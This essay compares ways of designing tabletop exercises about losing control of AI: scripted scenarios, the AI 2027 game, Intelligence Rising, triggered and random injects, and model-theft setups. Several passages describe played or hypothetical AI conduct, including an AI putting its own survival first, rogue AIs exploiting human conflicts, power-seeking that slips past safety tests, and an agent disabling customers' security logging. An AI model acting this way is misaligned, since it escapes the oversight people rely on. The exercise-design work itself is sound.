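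The idea of a targeted shutdown came partly from the turn 1 scenario, which already has the government considering whether to shut down digital systems. The players wanted to switch off only the riskiest machines, which would require a list of what is in use and where. They pointed out that the government would need the manufacturers' help, and that some manufacturers would be outside the United States because many robots are imported. Some players argued that shutdown switches would have to be physical, in case the attacker controlled the software. Two groups also discussed the risks of building these switches into so many products, including the risk to civil rights.

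Other ideas came up in only one or two runs. One group realised that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, so the government would need a secure way to communicate before it could coordinate anything. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some thought the scale of the threat might justify it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. In an exploratory exercise, the number of groups that raise a point is a poor guide to its value, and the communications problem is no less serious because only one group in four noticed it.

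Readers can't always tell whether an idea came from the players or from RAND. Players discussed courses of action prepared by their fictional staff, which RAND had written, and Smith and colleagues don't reproduce the full list. A player who supported one of these options was exercising judgement but may not have thought of it. In the 1995 exercises, the organisers also introduced an idea of their own, a "minimum essential information infrastructure", meaning a core of systems and rules that would keep the country functioning during an attack. Players liked it, and Molander and colleagues then recommended studying whether it was feasible. Trying out an idea this way is fine as long as readers know where it came from. Publishing the prepared options alongside the results would solve most of the problem.

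### Changing the scenario between runs

RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency and its prepared options between runs to sharpen the discussion. It had done the same in 1995, when the scenario went through several versions. These changes made the groups somewhat harder to compare, although comparability was the original reason for using a script. If the fourth group talked more about a subject than the first, the cause might be its eight government staff or a rewritten briefing. For a small exploratory study, a better scenario seems worth this loss of comparability, provided that the organisers record what they changed and when.

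For future runs, Smith and colleagues suggest variants in which players can quickly analyse and attribute the attack, or in which the United States has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. The aim is to learn which capabilities would actually help, since the first four runs could only show which ones players wanted.

A good first test would be to give some groups a tool that identifies the AI agents during turn 1, while others play the original version. If the groups with the tool quickly agree to approach China, the case for investing in attribution becomes stronger. If they still argue about China because half the players suspect that Beijing built the agents or will exploit the chaos, faster attribution would not have solved their problem. A tool that is always right would remove the uncertainty that turn 1 depends on, so one that is sometimes wrong would make the exercise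 more realistic.

RAND's published results on Robot Insurgency still come from the four runs in 2025. RAND has begun to publish the wider synthesis it promised, but on other scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic and social disruption that RAND held between April 2025 and May 2026.

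Another variant could give players a finished playbook and ask them to criticise it, much as CISA tested its draft playbook. The designers of a loss-of-control exercise could then fill in the expected-action box from the playbook instead of guessing.

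## The case for fixing only the starting conditions

RAND wrote the second turn of Robot Insurgency before anyone played the first, so nothing the players advised could change it. Other designers write only the opening. They describe in detail the world as it stands on the day play begins, give each player a character with its own aims, and let everything afterwards come from what the characters do to one another.

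The main argument for fixing only the starting conditions is that nobody knows how an AI crisis would unfold. Planners who script a power cut can get advice from people who have been through one, but nobody has that kind of experience with loss of control. A script about it therefore mostly reflects its author's guess, and the exercise tests how well players respond to that guess.

A scriptwriter also has to work out what every party in an AI crisis would do, including Beijing, a company's executives and the AI itself, and how each would respond to the others. In emergent play, a different person concentrates on each party throughout the exercise. A player who badly wants China to catch up will look for opportunities that the scriptwriter never considered, and several such players together can produce events that no author foresaw.

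Early decisions can also succeed or fail. A group that isolates its data centres on the first day finds out whether that helped, although the answer depends on a facilitator's judgement of what the isolation achieves. Another drawback is that the runs are hard to compare, which led Millot and colleagues to reject a two-sided game in the 1990s.

### An exercise that opens in April 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The group also runs a tabletop exercise that starts partway through the story. It reports on its *About Us* page that it has run the exercise over 30 times. A session takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

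The exercise starts in a fictional April 2027. A US company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI system that programs better than people do. China is close behind and has stolen the system's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run a copy. Research is speeding up on both sides.

The players then take their roles. *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it’s time to start gaming out AI’s future* (Goldman, 2025) describes a 2025 session in which the roles included the US president and chief of staff, the Chinese government and its AI companies, Taiwan, NATO, the leading Western AI company and its rivals, the press and public, and the AI systems.

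From there the runs diverge. The AI Futures Project reports that most end with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. The AI follows human intentions in some runs but not in others. Governments sometimes fail to react and cede power to the leading company. Every run has had cyberattacks, some have had an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a third world war. The designers of a scripted exercise would have had to choose one of these endings.

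The designers start in April 2027 because it is the last period in their story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They thought major government intervention was unlikely before somebody had built an automated research engineer, and they doubted that any company's security would soon be good enough to stop China. They also saw the race between companies and countries tightening. They expected major governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027. This is a sensible way to choose a starting point, because the designers write only the part of the story they can forecast and leave the rest to the players.

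### How the opening compares with real events

The fictional April 2027 is now only months away, and real AI progress is behind the story's schedule. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gave new forecasts for a closely related milestone, the "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gave a median forecast of mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave mid 2030.

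Kokotajlo also estimated that real events were moving at roughly 65% of the story's speed. The story reaches its opening position two years after publication. At 65% speed, those 24 months become about 37, which gives May 2028. The group had allowed for some delay. Although 2027 was its single most likely year at the time of publication, its AI Futures Project forecasters already had somewhat later medians.

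A wrong date does little harm to an exercise, because the organisers can change the calendar. What governments do with the extra year matters more. Real officials have had a warning that the officials in AI 2027 lacked. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that US vice president JD Vance had read the story. It also described the Trump administration in July 2026 as having just come around to the idea of AI safety.

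The designers' prediction about governments may still come true, since a warning is not a major intervention, but it is less likely to than it was in 2025. On technology, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits AI 2027 with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, rewrote the text of AI 2027 in a livelier style, so he isn't a neutral judge.

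Outsiders can't easily check the prediction about security, since a company might not know somebody had copied its weights, or might keep quiet about it. The designers' assumption about inactive governments now looks the weakest. Anyone reusing the opening today could keep the coder and the theft, but should tell the US players that their government has already heard warnings about a race like this one.

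The AI Futures Project has changed the political situation at the start of some sessions, apparently without changing the stage of AI development. One variant began about nine months before superintelligence, roughly the gap between April 2027 and the end of that year, when superhuman AI arrives in the original story. In the group's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing decisive. On that timetable, a session starting nine months before superintelligence would begin in 2029 or early 2030.

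### An afternoon as a rogue AI

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI in the session that Goldman describes. He writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that he first rolled dice to find out what his character valued. The AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, and the AI became more capable every round, including at training stronger AI systems.

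Adler got his AI's motive from a dice roll and had to work out how to act on it. Other characters asked his AI for advice about superintelligence, although it had a stake in the answer. Then a second player joined as a rogue AI in the hands of the Chinese government. Adler told Goldman he was surprised that the biggest power struggle might be among AI systems, not between AI and people. He concluded that people need to monitor the messages AI agents send one another. RAND's scenario couldn't have led anyone to that conclusion, because its AI never communicates, and a writer planning a story about humans against a rogue AI could easily leave the idea out.

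It is less clear how far the second AI emerged from play. The theft in the opening already gives China a copy of the American system, so a rival AI could easily follow. Goldman calls the extra player a surprise addition and doesn't report whose idea it was. It was an inject if the facilitator decided on it, but a consequence of play if a Chinese player chose to develop the stolen system and lost control of it. The two may feel the same to the players, but organisers should record which one happened, because they can learn about the choices that lead to rival AIs only from the second.

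AI abilities in the session also followed a script, growing at the pace forecast in AI 2027. Players were free mainly to shape the politics around the technology.

Another limit, as Adler points out, is that he isn't a superintelligence and a real one would probably have better plans. Emergent play is supposed to produce moves that a scriptwriter would miss, but the AI, the most important character, can only make moves that a person can think of. A facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's plans succeed more often than a human's would, but the AI's strength then depends on how generous the facilitator is.

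### Two sessions with opposite endings

One player compared two sessions of the exercise that started from different premises. In the first, which resembled the group's "Plan A", the US executive branch was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause succeeded and the humans won easily.

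In the second session, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent player, and it considered both the risk of extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, and this time the AIs won easily.

The player's explanation is bargaining power. Without a deal, the United States probably wins the race and accepts some risk of an AI takeover, while China does badly. So when the United States proposes a deal, China will accept almost any terms that give it a share of the future. When China proposes one, it has very little to offer a country that is ahead and doesn't mind the risk. In the second session, China couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

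Smaller events in the same session show what emergent play does well. Conventional missiles destroyed data centres and removed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan's chip production then mattered even more, because each month's output was larger relative to the computing power that remained. A scriptwriter might well have thought of the missiles, but the effect on Taiwan only becomes obvious once somebody has to play the next turn. The AI companies' safety tests also failed, because they were designed mainly to detect flagrant misconduct and this AI sought power while keeping within some ethical limits.

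Still, two sessions are very weak evidence about the premise. The AI player draws the AI's goals from a range that includes good, bad and mixed goals, so the two groups may have faced quite different AIs. Kokotajlo thought the China team could have played more aggressively, in which case a bolder group might have done better from the same start. The late opening also left China little time to act.

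The premise also changed in more than one way, since China became worried and capable while the United States stopped being either. Much of the first result was already in its premise, which had the US government leading a pause agreement. To separate these causes, the organisers would need repeated runs that changed one thing at a time.

The player also doubted that real AI systems would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises. In "Optimal China", the AIs used every conflict between humans to advance their goals. If the facilitator overestimated how well that would work, the AIs may have won because of the ruling on persuasion, and China's weak bargaining position may have mattered much less than it seemed.

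### Why Intelligence Rising acquired rules

Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about a race to build advanced AI, has a longer published record. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games, which three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

The game began in 2018 as free-form role play and stayed that way until the second half of 2019, when its designers spent five days at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford turning it into a tabletop game. The new version had four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. In each turn, every team committed to its moves before learning what the others had chosen. A team could take two policy actions of any kind and divide its research effort across a fixed tree of technologies. The facilitator used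 the team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power to help decide whether an action succeeded.

Players still wrote their own actions, and these still caused events that nobody had scheduled. In the Paris session that opens TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the US team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator chose that effect, and another moderator might have decided instead that China would hurry to build its own chip factories.

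Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the rules they added more fully than their reasons for adding them, but some of the reasons are clear enough. The limit of two policy actions meant that a government team couldn't deal with everything at once. The designers had tried other teams in the free-form games, but those that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it directly had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. Facilitators also found it hard to judge unlimited actions on the spot in a game that covers AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers.

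In *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a game designer describes the problems of running a game without rules that limit players' actions. About 40 people played The Endgame, an AI wargame, over three rounds. A company could release a new model, or China could launch a cyberattack, simply by declaring it. Players were limited only by their imagination, their characters' motives and the game master's discretion, so they couldn't tell what the game master would allow. Three players representing the public grumbled for two rounds and then launched some sort of coup against the US government, which the game never resolved. The designer proposes making players spend resources such as computing power, talent and money to act.

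Rules make some patterns more likely, which complicates any claim about what recurs without a script. The table separates the two contributions for five patterns from Intelligence Rising:

| Recurring pattern | What the game supplied | What the players supplied |
|---|---|---|
| China's government and its technology company act as one | Two separate teams | They planned most turns together, although nobody had told them to |
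| Teams spy on rivals and steal AI research | A cyber power score and the option of secret actions | The decision to steal, often while condemning others in public |
| Parties break AI treaties | In some games, a private question to each party about whether it will comply | Usually at least one defection |
| Elections disrupt US policy | A dice roll for the presidency every two turns | How differently the new president behaves |
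| Global stability falls, often from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by turn 4 | A stability score, and harmful side effects built into new AI products | Hostile actions, and policies that came too late |

The first row is the best evidence that players will create a pattern themselves, because the rules treat the two teams like any other pair. The designers had much more influence on the pattern in the fourth row, because they scheduled the elections.

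In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team ever took it, even though many players knew the field of AI safety well, and this is more troubling than any result in the table. The designers didn't script that choice, but they may have encouraged it. The game has formal victory conditions, and teams often reach the most advanced AI on the final turn, when they can't delay to a later one. A real company would still exist the following year, so the finding is more useful as a warning about races than as an estimate of how companies would behave.

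The evidence has other weaknesses, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the analysis, and they accept that they pushed narratives in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly. They also completed the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and much of the remaining evidence therefore depends on memory.

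Even with all these rules, different facilitators handled events such as the nationalisation of a company differently. The team added a "policy tree" in 2023, and the analysis leaves out games that used it. Intelligence Rising now exists in five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The game's history suggests that designers who begin with free play soon want some structure, if only to leave the facilitator less to invent.

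### Whether a strong opening is itself a script

Critics of emergent play can object that its designers still script events, but place them before play begins. When the AI Futures exercise starts, the coder already exists, the theft has succeeded and the race has begun, so no player can prevent the theft by spending more on security. And if every session opens just after one rival has spied on the other, it isn't very surprising that every session contains cyberattacks.

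About 25 tabletop exercises informed the writing of AI 2027, according to the AI Futures Project, and later exercises now take their opening and pace from the story. If new players produce events like those in the story, they may be repeating what earlier players thought, so their agreement is weak evidence that the story is right.

The choice of characters and the assumed speed of AI progress can also steer play. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* suggests that casting only the United States and China may presuppose conflict between them, and favors a small community of powers with shifting alliances. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster than their median estimates so that players would take fast progress seriously. They later found that the faster timeline had been more accurate than their estimates.

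The objection is correct, but it applies less strongly here than to a full script, because an opening fixes only what is true on one day. The same start has led to aligned and misaligned AI, and to peace and world war, and those differences must come from the players, the dice or the facilitator. It therefore makes sense to discount whatever happens in every run, since the opening may have caused it, and to look harder at what varies. We can learn very little from the cyberattacks, and it would be much more useful to know what the players did differently in the few runs that ended in world war.

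Designers can also change the starting conditions. Axios reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project now recommends a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, which would delay superintelligence to 2040. An exercise that begins nine months before superintelligence can barely test that idea, because most of the plan would be carried out years earlier. A version that opened before the theft, with no superhuman coder and both governments still deciding whether to negotiate, would let players reach such a deal or fail to.

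## The case for events triggered by play or drawn by chance

Players' decisions can't change the next event in Robot Insurgency. They can in the AI Futures exercise, but the facilitator has to work out the consequences on the spot. Designers can get some of the benefits of both approaches by writing events in advance and letting play or chance decide whether and when each one happens. The facilitator then has prepared material that fits the ground truth, and the players' decisions still affect what comes next. This requires a lot of extra writing, much of which any one group will never see.

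### Events that wait for a condition

Masaryk University in the Czech Republic has built its exercise software around conditional injects. *From Paper to Platform* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2024) describes the INJECT Exercise Platform, a web application in which several teams of students work through the same crisis in parallel. The platform tracks a list of milestones for each team, which are true-or-false conditions such as "this team has answered the manager's email".

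Designers can trigger an inject at a set time or when a team reaches, or fails to reach, a milestone. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated firewall. When a student enters an internet address to block, the team reaches a milestone and receives the next inject. Other teams don't get that inject until they do the same.

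A class in November 2023 shows why it helps to trigger events by what players do. Twelve teams of three students dealt with a phishing attack on their university. They took 15.5 minutes on average to visit the compromised website, with the fastest team taking about eight minutes and the slowest 30. A message about the website at minute 20 would have reached the fastest team late and made no sense to the slowest, which reached four other milestones before visiting the site. Five of the 12 teams never dealt with the simulated employees who wrote to them. A fixed script would have continued as if they had, whereas a trigger for a missed action can make an ignored employee complain to the head of the university.

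### Trigger rules for an hour-long AI crisis

Suppose the players run an AI company whose customers use its AI agent to manage their computer networks. At minute 0, they learn that the agent has switched off some of the security logging at one customer. In the ground truth, it has done the same at a second customer, which nobody has noticed. The designers write three rules:

| Minute | Milestone to check | If true, send | If false, send |
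|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The company has told the government | A: An official asks for the agent's activity records within the hour | B: A journalist calls about the incident and asks whether the government knows |
| 35 | The company has suspended the agent everywhere | C: A hospital asks who will run its network tonight | D: The second customer discovers that its logging is off too |
| 50 | The company has warned its other customers | E: Several customers ask what evidence would show that the agent is safe | F: A customer publishes its own account and accuses the company of a cover-up |

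A company that rings the ministry at minute 12, leaves the agent running and warns nobody gets A, D and F. Each rule has an "if false" column, so play continues whatever the players do. Designers easily forget that column. According to Vykopal and colleagues, thinking in conditions is the hardest change for people used to writing stories. Designers who rush this change produce exercises that read well but stall when trainees miss an action the designer thought obvious.

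The table still leaves some decisions open, such as whether a player who texts a friend at the ministry has told the government. Software needs a definition it can check, such as a message to a particular address. In a spoken exercise, the facilitator should write the definition down beforehand, or two groups may get different events for the same action.

The journalist's question also works as a hint. If the company rings the ministry at minute 22, it may do so only because of B, so observers should record whether the call came before or after B. The designers also have to decide whether A can still follow B. It probably should, since a real official would want the records either way.

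### What branching costs

An exercise with k yes-or-no branch points has 2^k possible paths. The three rules above give eight, and ten rules would give 1,024. RAND reported on four runs of Robot Insurgency. The same number of runs of this crisis would leave at least four of its eight paths unplayed.

Four runs can cover at most four different paths. If both answers were equally likely at every branch, they would cover about 3.3 on average. If four groups out of five made the same choice at each branch, the average would fall to about 2.6. Designers therefore learn least about the paths that unusual groups take, which are also the most likely to contain mistakes.

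The number of events to write can grow just as quickly. If every event led to its own successors, three branch points would need 14 events (two, then four, then eight) and ten would need 2,046. The table needs only six because its branches rejoin. A company reaches the same check at minute 35 whether it gets A or B. Each extra branch point then adds two events, so ten would need 20.

Rejoining the branches makes the players' choices matter less, though. Telling the government early changes only the next 15 minutes, after which an open company faces the same check as a secretive one. A real official who heard at minute 12 might have sent engineers by minute 35, or ordered the company to suspend the agent. Players could reasonably conclude that early notification makes little difference, when the designers rejoined the branches only to reduce the amount they had to write.

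A partial remedy is to carry earlier milestones forward and change the details of later events. In D, for example, the news about the second customer could come from a government engineer if the company has been open, and from the journalist if it hasn't. The players see an effect of their earlier decision, and the designers write a second version of one message instead of a new branch. But someone still has to check that each version makes sense for every group that could receive it.

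Branching exercises are also hard work to run. In 25 exercises with 743 trainees between October 2024 and March 2026, Vykopal and colleagues found that a branching structure could look elegant on a whiteboard but need more help than instructors could give. When several teams reach a milestone that an instructor has to judge, some of them have to wait. Fully automating the exercise removes the wait, but limits it to answers that software can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. That would be a serious limitation in a loss-of-control exercise, where the most valuable answer may be one that nobody listed.

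### Injects held in reserve

Event 7A in the power-cut exercise had a written trigger, but facilitators often release contingency injects on their own judgement. Timothy Riecker, who designs emergency exercises, recommends always keeping some in reserve. In blog posts including *Build a Smart Exercise and Respond to the Unexpected*, he advises controllers to watch for players who look bored or overwhelmed, or who don't follow through on what they started. Players may also finish early, which can be just as awkward for the organisers.

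Riecker's example comes from a 2013 documentary about the USS Freedom, an American warship. The navy wanted to test the ship's guns against remote-controlled fast boats. The captain disabled the boats with the ship's wake, so the guns never fired. The lead controller was clearly annoyed, although the captain had solved the problem. A second group of boats, too far away for the wake to reach, would have tested the guns without overruling the captain. Riecker puts much of the blame on unclear objectives or rules, and says a better briefing might have prevented the incident.

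The AI company could do something similar by suspending the agent everywhere at minute 3. If the ground truth contains no other copy of the agent, it would be better for the facilitator to accept the suspension than to announce that the agent had secretly copied itself to another network. The company's largest customer could then threaten to leave unless the agent is running again by the evening. This would give the players another hard decision that follows from what they did, whereas inventing a copy would undo a good decision to protect the plot and teach them that acting quickly is pointless.

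It is harder to tell when players are stuck. The instructors at Masaryk were told to help struggling teams by emailing them within the exercise, but Švábenský and colleagues report that they couldn't easily identify the right moment because the teams never stopped talking. They suggest measuring how long teams usually take to reach each milestone and offering help once that time has passed. This works after an exercise has been run several times, but not on the first run. In an exploratory exercise, a long argument about whether to suspend the agent may also be what the organisers want to hear.

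### Drawing events at random

In HAIWIRE, a card game about AI failures, players draw events at random. The game comes from IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies. The deck has 20 incident cards and 40 inject cards. According to IQT Labs' *HAIWIRE Short Play Rules*, players draw an incident and spend about two minutes planning a response. In one incident, a company's chess robot has fractured a child's finger. The incident card's colour sets the number of injects: two for green, three for yellow and four for red, which marks incidents with injuries or deaths.

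The players read the first inject, spend two minutes revising their plan, and roll a ten-sided die. On a 1 to 7, the response fails and the inject stays in play as an unsolved problem. On an 8 or 9, the response partly succeeds and the players discard the inject. After either result, they go on to the next inject. A 10 resolves the whole incident.

Random draws add variety with little effort. HAIWIRE's 60 cards give 800 pairings of an incident with its first inject, and neither the players nor the facilitator can predict the next event. The designer also can't steer a group towards a favourite conclusion by choosing which events the group faces.

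Events drawn by chance may not fit together, however. One IQT Labs card describes an overzealous profanity filter that blocks people's messages, and the next draw could be an inject in which the incident has injured a group of toddlers. The mismatch may get a laugh and prompt a useful discussion in a training session. But in a loss-of-control exercise, it would mislead players who are trying to work out whether an AI system is acting deliberately, because they would treat the unrelated event as a clue.

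The result of the die roll also doesn't depend on what the players said, so a brilliant plan and a foolish one both have a 70% chance of failure. If every inject calls for a roll, a red incident has a 34% chance of producing a 10 at some point, against 19% for a green one, because the players roll more often in a red incident. The most serious incidents are therefore the most likely to end by luck. Four good-news cards, which end an incident without a roll, widen the gap. IQT Labs makes the die optional in the longer version of the game, and organisers who want to discuss the quality of a response should probably leave it out.

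Other games connect chance to play more closely. In the *Rolls & Responders Game Manual* from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, one die randomises the scenario at the start and another determines whether actions succeed. The players and facilitator first agree on each task's difficulty, which the centre's *Quick Guide Facilitator* sets as the number they must reach on a 20-sided die, so a good plan can improve their odds.

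Backdoors & Breaches, a card game about cyberattacks from Black Hills Information Security (2020), uses chance to time its injects. The Incident Master, who runs the game, draws an inject card and shares it with the players if they roll a 1 or a 20 on a 20-sided die, or if they fail three times in a row. The last rule amounts to a contingency inject with a clear trigger, so the facilitator doesn't have to guess whether the group is stuck.

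Designers of an AI crisis could limit the draw to events that fit the ground truth. They could also draw the ground truth before play, for example whether the agent switched off the logging deliberately or because of a software fault. They would then need a set of clues for each possibility. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes something similar for large games, with adjustable starting conditions and random events midway through play, but its designer hadn't yet built such a game.

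Drawing events by chance also helps research. Companies that receive A have already shown that they are more open than those that receive B, so if they do better later, the reason may be the people and not the event. If a coin flip decided which groups heard from the official, the groups would differ only by luck, and a difference in their later decisions would be better evidence of the inject's effect. Four runs would be far too few for this, but an automated platform with dozens of teams might provide enough.

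### Events written by a language model

Prewritten events can respond only to choices their author expected, but a language model can write an event for any choice, which could remove much of the work of branching. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 works on AI in wargames and classified the games by how much freedom they give the players and the adjudicator, the person or program that decides what a move leads to. Masaryk's simulations let teams write their own answers but release most events by fixed rules. Using a model to invent events gives the adjudicator freedom as well, and Matlin and colleagues found few attempts to automate games in which both have that freedom.

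IQT Labs built Snow Globe, an early system in which language models can play any role, including the moderator who writes injects and decides results. Hogan and Brennen (2024) found in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* that adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the model's instructions could produce events no player had caused. The model sometimes repeated itself from one move to the next, or invented plans that the players had never made. The model was small enough to run on a gaming laptop, so we can infer little about current systems from its error rate. Invented plans are still worth checking for, because players will stop trusting an exercise that credits them with decisions they didn't make.

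A later version could generate injects from the players' decisions. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a game that IQT and the CIA held in April 2025, in which six people worked through a geopolitical crisis with AI assistants. Respondents rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. These figures fit four respondents better than six, and the published questions were mostly about the assistants, so the results provide almost no evidence about the quality of the injects.

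Some of the assistants' replies ended too early, while others were so long that they discouraged people. In testing, a small model also kept turning to diplomacy, even when its assigned character would have done something else. A model that did this as moderator would make every foreign government in an AI crisis more reasonable than the designers intended.

*Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* describes grim, the chat bot of Sentinel, a group that prepares for global catastrophes. The bot divides the moderator's job between two models. When a player types an action, a "forecaster" model lists possible outcomes and gives each a weight. The program picks one at random according to the weights, and a "game master" model turns it into a story. The random draw keeps the game master from always choosing the most dramatic outcome. But the weights are a model's guesses, so an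 outcome that comes up in 10% of games may not have a 10% chance in reality.

Players can also ask the bot for information or give it facts to treat as true. This helps a group explore a scenario together, but in a test it would let players change the ground truth. Sentinel built grim partly to save labour. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project told Sentinel that preparing the rules and printed materials for his team's exercise took about a month of work, and that varying the starting situation took effort. Sentinel reports practical lessons from its early games, such as the value of keeping emergency supplies at home, but no formal test of the bot.

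*Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, 2025) describes a three-day US Army War College game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, in which teachers used a language model but stayed in charge. After each turn, they gave both sides' plans to the model, which recommended an outcome and drafted a timeline and an intelligence report for the students. In large battles, the teachers decided the result and the model estimated the losses. The teachers had to correct facts the model invented. The government-supplied tool also kept freezing and losing information, so they switched to commercial ones despite worries about security. Although the model could respond to whatever the students did, the teachers changed some outcomes so that students would face a particular problem, such as recovering a disabled ship.

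Several projects use the model for narrower tasks. The exercise generator in *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) keeps the timeline fixed and uses a model only to word selected security alerts. All seven requests in the recorded run returned text, so the software works, but this doesn't show that the alerts were any good. At Masaryk, Vykopal and colleagues found AI tools useful for rewriting emails in a character's voice, producing variants of injects and spotting gaps in the milestones. The tools could not judge whether the milestone logic was sound or the difficulty right for the trainees. Vykopal and colleagues also mention a platform by Watkins and colleagues in which AI agents write the injects themselves, but its developers were still waiting for ethics approval to evaluate it.

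Two other problems come up when a model writes a lot of material. The scenario generator in *Framing the Game* (2025) repeated characters and plots until the researchers gave it summaries of its earlier stories and asked for something different. *CriticaLLM* (2026), which presents an automated game master for role-playing games, warns that a long adventure can still contain more text than a model can process at once. An hour-long crisis is unlikely to reach that limit, but an exercise lasting several days might, and the model could then contradict something it wrote for the players on the first morning. For a loss-of-control exercise, it is safest at present to give the model a fixed list of facts, have it draft each message, and have a facilitator read the draft before the players do.

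Models can also act as the players and explore paths that no human group has followed. Snow Globe played through HAIWIRE in less than a minute, while a small group of people may need 20 minutes or more. But War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that language models playing wargames provide data about language models, not about human behaviour. Simulated players could go through all eight paths of the AI company's crisis and find a message that contradicts an earlier one or a rule that never releases anything, but they can't show whether real executives would phone the government before minute 20.

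## Designing a model theft or a capability announcement

A scripted model theft or capability announcement can raise the risk of losing control of an AI system even if the system does nothing unusual. If spies steal a company's best model, or a rival announces a better one, the company has less time to test its own AI and more reason to keep using a system it doesn't fully trust. People and organisations cause both events, so designers can write them without specifying the AI's goals.

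### Five facts to settle about a theft

Players who hear that somebody has stolen a model will immediately ask what the thief took and who it was. The staff who answer need to agree with one another, so the designer should fix five facts before play. For an imaginary American company, they might look like this:

| Fact to fix | Ground truth | What players hear first |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief took | A complete copy of the weights, but not the training code | "A large amount of data" has left the company's servers |
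| When | The thief made the copy on 1 May, and the company noticed on 1 June | The company noticed this morning |
| Who knows | The thief, the chief executive and six security staff | The chief executive is ringing the White House first |
| Who did it, and how sure investigators are | A foreign intelligence service, helped by an employee | Investigators suspect a foreign state but can't rule out a criminal gang |
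| Whether the thief can run the copy | Yes, and it can develop the model further | Intelligence agencies need two weeks to estimate this |

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a theft of this kind and shows why each fact matters. In the story, Chinese spies regularly steal algorithmic secrets, which help a rival build its next model. The weights are much harder to steal, but they give the thief a finished model. China gets the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. Its developer updates the model every day, so the stolen copy immediately starts to go out of date, and by March the developer has Agent-3, which codes better than any human.

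Before the theft, only the team that built Agent-2, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and the Chinese spies know what the model can do. The Chinese government therefore knows more about it than most US officials do. A designer who borrows this arrangement has to decide which players are among the officials who know, and brief them separately.

If an AI system monitoring the company's network detects the transfer and the signs of a state operation are unmistakable, the president can move straight to retaliation. That suits an exercise about retaliation, but the designer should leave more doubt if the exercise is about investigating a theft.

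The last fact determines how much the thief gains and whether retaliation can work. By February 2027, China has put 40% of its AI computing power into a single protected zone with no outside network connections, and the American cyberattacks do no serious immediate damage there. A designer who hasn't decided where the thief keeps its computers will have to improvise the result of the first counterattack.

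### How much a stolen copy is worth

Suppose a company leads its closest rival by six months, meaning that the rival's best model today matches what the company had six months ago. The rival then steals a one-month-old copy of the company's best model. If the rival has the computing power to run and develop it, the rival is now about one month behind, and the company has lost five months of its lead.

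How long this lasts depends on what the rival can do with the copy. The table below assumes that the company improves at a steady pace and that the rival's own research would stay six months behind without the copy.

| What the rival can do with the copy | Months behind on day one | Months behind after six months |
|---|---|---|
| It can't run the copy | 6 | 6 |
| It can run the copy but not develop it | 1 | 6 |
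| It can develop the copy at half the company's pace | 1 | 4 |
| It can develop the copy at the company's pace | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the copy is seven months old by the end, so the rival's own models have overtaken it. In the third row, the rival falls behind by another half a month each month, so after ten months it is six months behind again. If r is the rival's pace as a share of the company's, the gap after t months is 1 + (1 − r)t, up to a maximum of six months. Even a rival that used to keep up could plausibly slow to half the company's pace, because a developer near the front has fewer ideas to copy.

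Delay also reduces what the rival gains from the theft. If its engineers need two months to get the model working on their own chips, the copy is three months old by the time they can use it.

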